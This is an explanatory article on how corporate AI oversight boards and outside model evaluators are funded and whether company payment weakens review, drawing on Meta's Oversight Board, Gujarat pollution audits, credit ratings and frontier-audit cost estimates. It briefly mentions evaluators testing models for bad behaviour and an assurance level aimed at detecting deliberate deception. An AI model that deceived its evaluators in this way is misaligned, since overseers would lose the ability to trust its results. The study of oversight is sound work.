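# Securing independent funding for corporate AI oversight bodies

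## What corporate AI oversight bodies are and how they are paid

A corporate AI oversight body checks the decisions of a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence, but is not run by that company's management. It may be a board, trust, council or outside reviewer. One body may decide whether a social network was right to delete a post, while another may test a new AI model before release or check whether a company's safety procedures work in practice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six possible jobs: advising the company's directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and giving whistleblowers someone to go to.

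Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any such model can do at the time. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories promised, among other things, to have an independent outside evaluator assess their safeguards. The company being evaluated usually pays the evaluator.

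### Four kinds of body

The simplest kind is an internal committee made up of the company's own employees. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has an Institutional Review Committee that oversees its human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Insiders find information easily and understand how the company works. But senior management can disband an internal committee at any time, the committee cannot enforce anything, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. It hardly counts as an oversight body by the definition above. A committee of the company's directors fits the definition better, because directors supervise management and can replace senior executives. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that under the White House accord, each company is to designate an independent board committee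 to oversee the safety controls.

An outside board with binding powers is much rarer. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or allow posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the board can uphold or overturn these decisions, and Meta must carry out the result. Its wider policy recommendations are not binding; Meta undertakes only to consider and answer them. The board's rulings can bind Meta because the board is a separate legal entity and can sign a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues note that a company that ignores such a ruling is liable only for breach of contract. In 2023, Meta's was the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers, and those powers covered posts rather than the release of AI models.

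Advisory councils also consist of outsiders, but the company is free to ignore them. In 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Google promised to publish summaries of its discussions, but closed the council a week later after protests over some of the appointees. Councils influence companies mainly through publicity, including by resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned over a product plan because the company had not consulted them on it first.

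Hired outside evaluators are firms or nonprofit groups that test a company's models or inspect its safety procedures under an agreement with it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, looking for dangerous abilities in some tests and bad behaviour in others, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Their findings can embarrass the developer or delay a launch, but the developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

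Some outside evaluators take no fee. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, is funded by donations and refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It does accept access to their models and the tokens (the units in which developers meter a model's use) it needs to run its tests. This is in-kind support, meaning computing, model access or staff time that a company supplies instead of money. A developer could not cut METR's budget, but it could hamper METR's work by withdrawing access to its models.

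### Why the company under review usually pays

Schuett and colleagues thought the only plausible funders of an ethics board were the company itself and philanthropists. They considered state funding and research grants implausible.

The company tends to pay for its oversight body for several reasons. It usually sets up the body voluntarily, so no outside funder is in place. Even the White House accord, signed by a president, did not establish a common government-appointed auditor, Kumari notes, so each company has to find its own. Reviewers also need access to information that isn't public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A reviewer therefore needs the company's agreement before starting, and a fee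 is easy to add to that agreement. The company also benefits from the arrangement. Schuett and colleagues consider an outside board a more credible commitment than an internal one, and having one may make the company look more responsible.

Few people defend the arrangement as ideal. When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it said that pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund collects money from several payers, and someone other than the companies under review decides how to spend it. Anthropic has also written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The condition on dependence is looser than a ban on fees, because a large consulting firm with many clients could survive losing one of them, while a board with a single funder could not.

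Philanthropy looks more workable than it did in 2023. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the groups now offering independent evaluation grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, and that their leaders move between these groups, their funders and the AI companies. These ties do not show that any particular evaluation was wrong, but they do mean that refusing the company's money only partly secures independence.

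### Following a dollar from the company to the reviewer

Companies pay for internal committees through staff salaries and pay hired evaluators a fee. Meta funds its Oversight Board less directly, through a trust.

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one party, the settlor, hands over property for a stated purpose, and another person or firm, the trustee, holds and directs that property and must by law use it for that purpose. In the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2026) publishes, Meta is the settlor, a corporate trustee keeps the money, and six individual trustees direct its use. The trust owns a small company that employs the director and staff who support the Board's work, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Meta's money therefore goes to the corporate trustee, then on the individual trustees' instruction to the company, and from there to staff salaries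 and Board members' quarterly payments.

Whatever the funding route, someone has to decide how much money to give, how long to commit it for, who approves the spending, who hires the staff, and what happens when the money runs out.

The company normally sets the oversight body's budget alone. Schuett and colleagues found budgets ranging from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars a year, with Meta's Oversight Board near the top at $20 million. The money pays for members, outside experts, meetings, and staff who handle the members' administrative work.

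How long a funding commitment lasts matters as much as its size, and three arrangements are common. Under year-by-year funding, the company decides each year how much to give and can cut or withhold the money. A multi-year guarantee is a binding promise of stated sums for several years ahead. The company still holds the cash, so if it breaks the promise, the body has to enforce the contract, perhaps by suing its only funder. An irrevocable trust removes that problem for money already paid in, because the company has handed it over for a stated purpose and cannot take it back. Meta has used this kind of trust, and the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) commit it to funding the trust upfront for at least six years. Under the same bylaws, Meta uses the trust's annual reports to decide what it will give later.

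A company that controls an oversight body's spending can undermine even a generous funding commitment. If a council had a guaranteed $5 million a year but needed the company's finance department to approve every invoice, it could still hold meetings but might be unable to commission studies that the company found awkward. Meta's arrangement gives control over spending to others. The six individual trustees and the Board's co-chairs together manage the small company and approve its annual budget, and the corporate trustee releases money to it only when the individual trustees direct it to.

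The members of these boards mostly work part-time, and much of the reading and sorting is done before they see a file by the secretariat, the permanent staff who handle an oversight body's case preparation, research and administration. If the company picks those staff, or lends them from its own payroll, it has some influence over what the members get to consider. At Meta's Board, an executive director selects the staff and consults the managers about certain senior posts. Meta still supplies a good deal in kind, including the software in which members review cases and its own account of each case's history.

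The last decision is the easiest for funders to leave vague. A body's runway is how long it can operate on money it already holds. A board that holds $60 million and spends $20 million a year has a runway of three years. Cutting its spending to $15 million a year would extend the runway to four years, though the board would presumably review less each year. A top-up is a later, optional payment by the funder into a fund. At the original rate of spending, a $10 million top-up would extend this board's runway by six months.

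In 2026 Meta added $13 million to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028 (CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*). The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, describes the payment as going into the irrevocable trust (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Meta did not owe this money, since the trust agreement does not require anyone to add funds, apart from one clause on liability. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said the company had told Board members it may stop paying after 2028. As its money runs down, a body with an irrevocable trust therefore becomes more like one funded year by year, because further funding depends on whether the company still wants it to exist.

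### Two questions about the money

Schuett and colleagues think that review could be weaker when the company controls a board's budget year by year. A company that pays directly can use the money as leverage to bring the board's decisions closer to its own interests, so they prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that holds several years' funding. Their argument rests on incentives, which do not always determine how a board acts. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds, rebuked the company in April 2025 for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking operation. However, that board had multi-year funding, so the episode is poor evidence of how a board would behave if its budget came up for renewal every year.

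An evaluator could have a budget that no company can control and still be unable to afford to review frontier models. The $20 million a year that Schuett and colleagues report for Meta's Board is a poor guide to the amount needed, because it paid for part-time members to judge posts, with Meta's staff supplying the case histories. Testing a frontier model takes scarce technical expertise and a great deal of computing, and the science is unsettled. Anka Reuel, one of the three researchers behind the 2023 paper, told NPR that evaluations have many more sources of variation as they expand from a single model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together. More variation generally means that evaluators need more test runs to reach the same confidence in the result, and each run costs money.

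## Whether a company's control of the budget weakens review

Schuett and colleagues argue, in a few cautious sentences, that a company could use direct funding to steer a board's decisions. They cite no case of a company doing so.

A trust funded several years ahead passes the company's money through a third party and commits the company to an amount in advance. A company could do either without the other. Suppose it paid its oversight board through a trust but decided every January how much to put in. The board would be about as exposed as if the company paid its members directly. The board would be safer if the company paid it directly under a contract for five years of fixed payments. The company's leverage therefore comes mostly from its freedom to change the sum. It also depends on the board having no other source of money, and on the people who make the decisions knowing this and caring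 about it.

### How a budget could change a finding

An executive could openly threaten a council by telling its chair that next year's grant depends on a softer report. Such threats are probably rare, because a council member who receives one can take it to a newspaper.

A council that depends on a company for its budget may censor itself even if nobody at the company mentions money. Suppose the budget comes up for renewal every December, and in November the council has to choose between two studies, one of them about a product the company is about to launch. The members can see which study is safer for the budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that even a formally independent auditor might think that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues,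 2026) makes a similar point, drawing on earlier work about academic dependence on technology companies. Researchers who rely on a company for computing or model access feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them that access, even if nobody censors them. Self-censorship is also the hardest effect to detect, because the only sign of it may be that a study was never done.

A company can also get a lenient review by choosing a lenient reviewer, without any reviewer changing its judgment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade their mortgage-backed securities, and a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency went to another. Over time, the agencies that customers like get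 more of the work, whatever their individual analysts believe. AI developers currently choose and pay their evaluators too, and Kalkar and colleagues think this gives evaluators a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

A company may sincerely want a good review and still provide too little money for one. The reviewer then reads the company's summary instead of the underlying files, runs ten tests instead of a hundred, and truthfully reports finding no problem. Too little time has the same effect, and Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have reportedly demanded extremely short turnaround times from outside evaluators.

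A company can weaken review in different ways, and these need different remedies. Guaranteeing several years' funding would make a threat to cut the budget much less effective, and members would have less to worry about as renewal approached. It would do little good if the company had picked agreeable members to begin with. If the guaranteed sum is too small, the guarantee only prolongs the shortfall.

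### Why a paid reviewer might hold firm

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, yet few people dismiss all audited accounts as worthless. A company-funded oversight body could plausibly do honest work too.

Reputation is one reason a company's control of the budget might not weaken review. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments, so an auditor that sells a favourable finding damages the reputation its business depends on. Defenders of credit rating agencies have made a stronger version of this argument, according to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings from 1997 to 2007. They held that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth risking it.

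The company also has an interest in leaving its reviewer alone. It pays for outside review partly so that others will believe the result, and it would lose much of that benefit if it visibly punished a critic. Even a board with no legal power can cause the company trouble through publicity. Schuett and colleagues add that employees who side with the board can threaten to leave, which matters a lot to a company short of talent.

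Most part-time members of oversight bodies have other jobs. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus travel costs and $5,000 for each meeting attended. With two official meetings a year, members earned about $15,000 before travel costs. Losing this income probably mattered little to the members who resigned in 2022. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums, also for part-time work, so they would have more to lose. Resigning to stay independent can also weaken oversight. Axon's board effectively stopped operating after its members left, and the company replaced it with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

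Many reviewers belong to professions with their own standards, and would be ashamed to slant a report in a client's favor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends adopting some of the rules that support those standards in other fields, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before an auditor's staff can take jobs at a company they have audited, and limits on selling that company other services.

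The argument from reputation is the strongest of these, but it also has the clearest weakness. It assumes the reviewer needs a good reputation with the public. If the company under review does the hiring, a reviewer might earn more by being known as easy to deal with.

### When the reviewed firm hires its own auditor

Pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provide an unusually direct test of whether a company's control of the budget weakens review. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

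On paper, the scheme had most of the professional safeguards a defender of company-paid review could want. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

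In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 233 of 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 kept the existing system. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the technicians', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

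Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same kind of technicians to a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research centre that ran the trial with the regulator, says auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, when 59% were. The technicians found 19% of plants just under the limit, but the auditors put nearly three-quarters there, evidently because they invented readings that wouldn't attract attention.

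Auditors at plants under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Average pollution at these plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The most useful detail for the argument about professional duty is that some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid its fee than at plants that paid it directly, so better auditors in the new system can't explain the result. These firms knew how to report accurately and, under the old arrangement, often didn't. The result is less certain when each firm is compared only with itself and the technicians'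 readings are subtracted to allow for real changes in pollution. The improvement remained, but with a wider margin of error (p = 0.12, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight).

Audits under the old system were also underfunded. J-PAL puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000, so many auditors presumably never took all the readings. The plants had no reason to pay for measurements they didn't want, and an auditor who skipped them could charge less.

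These results can't be credited only to the change in who paid, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements as a package. They say they can't separate the effects, since they had too few plants to test each change alone. They also doubt that some of the changes would work on their own, because a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if the auditor were paid from a pool.

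There is some evidence on the other parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a technician had recently checked one of their readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a related study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonably high chance of an audit. A secure income may do little to keep auditors honest if nobody checks their work.

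### A judgement that nobody can remeasure

A technician can check a chimney measurement by repeating it, but much of an oversight body's work is closer to credit rating, where a reviewer weighs evidence and gives a grade that reasonable people could dispute. A credit rating indicates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest.

For years investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change, so that a general improvement in companies' finances would show up in both. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging them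 too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

In a summary of their study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. That was enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had a stronger motive, such as those likely to bring in larger fees or those with weaker credit.

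This comparison is observational, so other changes at S&P in 1974 could have contributed. It also can't establish which rating was right. Moody's, the benchmark, was already charging issuers, and S&P's earlier customers were investors, who may have preferred harsh grades. Still, it isn't obvious why general changes at S&P would raise ratings only where the fees or incentives were larger. Duflo and colleagues cite a later study by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

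This evidence suggests that concern for reputation restrains paid reviewers, but only partly. S&P did not start giving top grades to everyone who paid, and the average change was a fraction of a category. But ratings rose with the money involved, which doesn't fit the argument that no fee could be worth the risk to an agency's name. The results in Gujarat were much worse, and a likely reason is that auditors there had no public reputation to lose. The regulator thought the audits were unreliable and gave them only a formal review, whereas anyone who followed the bond market could compare S&P's grade with Moody's.

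### When the funder also runs the work

Medicine has far more data on funding and results than either of these fields, though it is a weaker test of the leverage argument. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that combines the results of medical studies, published a review of research on company sponsorship. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, it covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. One of those was a Cochrane review of 48 studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that in that review, company-sponsored studies were more likely than others to find that a drug or device worked and to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

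Research on drinks has produced a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had funded the study than when no company had. Among intervention studies, such as those that tested a drink on people, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

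None of this proves that the money changed the findings, because the funding was not assigned at random. Drug companies tend to pay for large trials of products they already have some reason to believe in, so their trials should succeed more often even if everyone involved is scrupulous. The people who designed the company trials may also have asked different questions.

Sponsors also did more than pay for trials. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a firm it had hired in only one of them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 more recent trials, all with at least some company funding. The results favoured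 the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone, against 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap was similar between trials with an industry author (92%) and those without one (79%). Because one company often supplies the money, staff and data, it is hard to say which matters most.

The same problem could arise in AI review. A company may give up control of an evaluator's fee and still choose which model version to hand over, supply the testing software and explain the results. The evaluator would then be in a somewhat similar position to the academics in the *Lancet* trials, whose names were on the paper while the sponsor handled the data.

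### Evidence from AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have measured whether payment changes what AI evaluators find. Kalkar and colleagues argue, mainly from the example of credit ratings, that developers should not pay evaluators they choose themselves. They want a compulsory pooled fund instead, but they have no study of AI evaluators showing what difference it would make.

Evidence is scarce because researchers have only a handful of leading developers and not many more evaluators to compare, and the contracts are mostly private. The larger difficulty is that AI testing has no agreed way to check who was right. In Gujarat, the researchers could treat the technicians' readings as the truth. But two honest evaluators can test the same AI model with different methods and reach different conclusions, so a gap between a paid evaluator's findings and an unpaid one's wouldn't by itself be evidence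 of bias.

Adan and colleagues come closest to a systematic study of dependence. They examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten national AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. They used published documents to record who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access it relied on. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling those resources never had more than partial independence.

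That result follows partly from how the study defines independence. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent if it can, among other things, keep its work going and test a system harshly without risking its access. An evaluator that depends on someone else's computing will usually fail to meet at least part of this definition. So the study shows how common dependence is, but it doesn't show whether dependent evaluators reported fewer problems than they should have. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls for the period of the grant, but they treat computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider may be able to withdraw them.

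Recent disputes between evaluators and developers have been about access and publication more than fees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

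OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators the following month. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms announced by Apollo Research, one of the four. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms address a kind of pressure that no funding arrangement could remove, because an evaluator with its own money still needs the company to give it access.

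Companies can also put pressure on employees who talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If the two are right, other employees will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if those evaluators are well funded.

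Anthropic may provide the first rough comparison between paid and unpaid review. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The comparison would be imperfect because Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, and so has other revenue at stake. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess. The nonprofits also have different skills and may examine different things. But if Accenture and the nonprofits examined the same models under similar terms, outsiders could see whether the paid evaluator consistently found less.

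### From auditors to a standing board

A standing oversight board differs from a hired auditor in ways that could either strengthen or weaken its review. A board with a single funder has more to lose than a Gujarat auditor or a rating agency with other clients. If bias grows with the amount at stake, as it did in the bond study, a board facing annual renewal is in a worse position than any of the reviewers in these studies.

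A company usually has only one board, and replacing it would be a public event, so a company that wants a lenient board has to get one through appointments. Schuett and colleagues recommend letting a board choose its own later members, because otherwise the company could change the board's direction over time. They also think members should not be removable for the substance of their decisions. A board with a guaranteed income would still need both rules.

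Publicity should protect a board better than it protected the pollution audits, because outsiders can criticise the reasons a board publishes. Meta's Oversight Board has publicly rebuked Meta, which funds it, although several years' money was already in a trust when it did so. But readers can judge only the cases a board decides to take. A board that avoided awkward subjects as its renewal approached could still publish well-argued decisions on everything else, and nobody would have a second assessment to compare them with.

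Members with other careers may be fairly safe from this pressure, but secretariat staff usually are not, because a full-time researcher could lose a whole salary if the company cut the budget.

None of these studies compared reviewers whose funding came up for renewal every year with reviewers whose funding was secure for five years. The case for long commitments rests on reasoning about incentives, supported by evidence that reviewers respond to incentives in general. That is a decent reason to take a precaution that costs the company little, but it doesn't show that a board with a long commitment must be independent.

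The Gujarat finding that applies most directly to oversight boards is about underfunding, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on how the board is set up. The auditors were paid 24,000 rupees for a job that cost 40,000, and many of them seem to have left part of it undone. A board that receives 60% of what its work costs would face the same choice, even if the company couldn't take the money back.

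## Working out what the review of frontier models costs

The researchers in Gujarat could tell that factories were underpaying because a full pollution audit had a known cost. There is no known cost for reviewing a frontier AI model. Evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they have no agreed list of tests to price. The public evidence consists of a few rough estimates by policy researchers, the budgets of two government institutes, and some scattered facts about what nonprofits spend.

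### Prices in the proposals

Schuett and colleagues record what ethics boards have received but don't recommend a sum. The budgets they list range from almost nothing to $20 million a year for Meta's Oversight Board, partly because the boards do very different amounts of work. Axon's board met twice a year, and an outside group, the Policing Project, gave it staff support, did research and drafted its reports. Meta's board had 22 members ruling on posts, and neither board tested AI models.

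*Frontier AI Auditing* gives prices for model review. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, who now runs AVERI, a think tank that wants outside audits to become routine at AI companies. The paper describes four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

| Level of assurance | What the auditors do | How long it takes | Estimated cost |
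|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Test one AI system from the outside, read some private documents and interview key staff | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check how staff make decisions in practice | Several months or more | About $1 million or more |
| High | Get full access to all models and review training runs and launches as they happen | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
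| Very high | Look for deliberate deception, including by testing hardware and inspecting buildings at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

These prices are for auditing one company. The paper recommends limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. After a limited audit, the auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But they could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they would have to take most of the company's statements at face value. For the extra money, a moderate audit could catch a company that published only its favourable test results, or that wrote a release procedure and then ignored it.

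Brundage and his co-authors give the figures "with very high uncertainty" and don't divide them into salaries, computing and other costs. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out evaluations, so the estimates may draw on experience for the lower assurance levels, but they can't for the higher ones, because the paper describes high assurance as very difficult today and very high assurance as infeasible.

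AVERI's own fundraising offers a rough check on these prices. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year with all costs included. At this rate, the price of a limited audit would cover between 8 and 16 months of one person's time, and $1 million would cover about 26 months, or roughly five people for five months. Both seem reasonable for the work described. But $4 million a year would pay for fewer than nine people, and a high-assurance team would have to study every model a company has, review its major decisions as they happen, and monitor its systems continuously, so "several million" looks too low. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, so its cost per person is only a loose guide to an auditor's.

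*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers a narrower job. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will look for in its models and what it will do about them, and a compliance review checks whether the developer followed it. The paper's discussion of costs gives no figure, but it explains what makes reviews more expensive. Reviewers usually charge by time, so a review costs more if the relevant information is scattered across many teams. Some costs are the same regardless of the review's size, which makes reviews relatively expensive for small companies.

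The cost also depends on what evidence the reviewer uses. Organisation charts and board minutes are cheap to review but give little assurance that anyone follows the rules. Tests of the models give the most assurance, but they need specialists and a great deal of computing. Grading a company directly against the promises in its framework is also cheap, but it leaves a lot to interpretation when the promises are vague. Results are firmer if someone first turns each promise into specific checks, such as whether two named employees are responsible for keeping a safety assessment up to date, but the company may have to hire a professional services firm to do this before the review starts.

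None of these three proposals gives a budget for a company's own oversight body. Schuett and colleagues discuss such bodies but don't recommend a sum, and the other two papers cover single engagements by outside firms. A standing board would have to pay its members and secretariat all year, even in months when the company releases nothing.

### What governments spend on testing AI models

The US and UK governments both run institutes that test frontier models, and their budgets are public. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money for NIST, puts CAISI's 2026 allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work. The $10 million is a ceiling, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations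 tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* as "up to $10,000,000", while the $55 million is a minimum.

In the presentation *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give CAISI's 2026 budget as $11.0 million, which presumably includes some other money that NIST counts towards it. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $28.0 million. The increase would let CAISI lead the government's testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and analyse leading Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, leaving aside projects that Congress had added. The administration evidently thought $11 million was too little for CAISI, since it asked for more while cutting nearly everything else at NIST. Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in June 2026.

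The UK's science and technology department planned £66 million for its AI Security Institute in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million in each of the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, or eight times CAISI's budget. DSIT says the later figures are meant to maintain the institute's current operations and that all its planned figures are a guide. The annual sum stays at £60 million until 2030, so it will buy less each year if salaries or computing costs rise.

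These budgets are mainly useful for checking whether an estimate is of the right order of magnitude. An institute tests models from many developers, while a company's oversight body would follow only one. Much of the British budget presumably goes to research on testing methods that a company's board could borrow. But the institutes mostly test models and spend little time on how a company makes its decisions, which a board would have to examine. CAISI's budget also shows only what Congress was willing to pay, and the administration asked for about two and a half times as much the following year.

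Financial auditing offers another comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. So there is precedent for a large company spending tens of millions of dollars on outside review. Enron's case also shows that a large fee doesn't guarantee a good audit, especially when the auditor earns even more from other work for the same client.

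### What the money pays for

Part-time members are a fairly small part of the cost. Schuett and colleagues find that most boards have between 10 and 20 members. If each of the 22 members of Meta's Board earned at least $100,000, the bottom of the reported six-figure range, their pay would have totaled at least $2.2 million, about a tenth of the Board's $20 million budget. Axon's members would have cost about $165,000 if everyone attended both meetings. Schuett and colleagues argue that complex, high-stakes cases need members who can engage with them closely, so reviewing model releases would take more of the members' time than either arrangement allowed. They found no outside board with full-time members, and warn that several full-time salaries would be a significant expense.

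Technical staff cost much more, because the people who can test a frontier model could usually work for the company that built it. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR competes with AI companies for staff, and that its fundraising limits its hiring because the companies' pay has risen so fast. A company-funded oversight body would have the same problem. Impala, a company that sells data on nonprofits, gives METR's 2025 operating budget as about $8.2 million on its page *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that METR has between 21 and 50 staff, which implies a total cost of roughly $164,000 to $390,000 per person. The range is wide because the staff estimate is loose, and METR may have grown a good deal during the year. Even the top of the range is below AVERI's figure.

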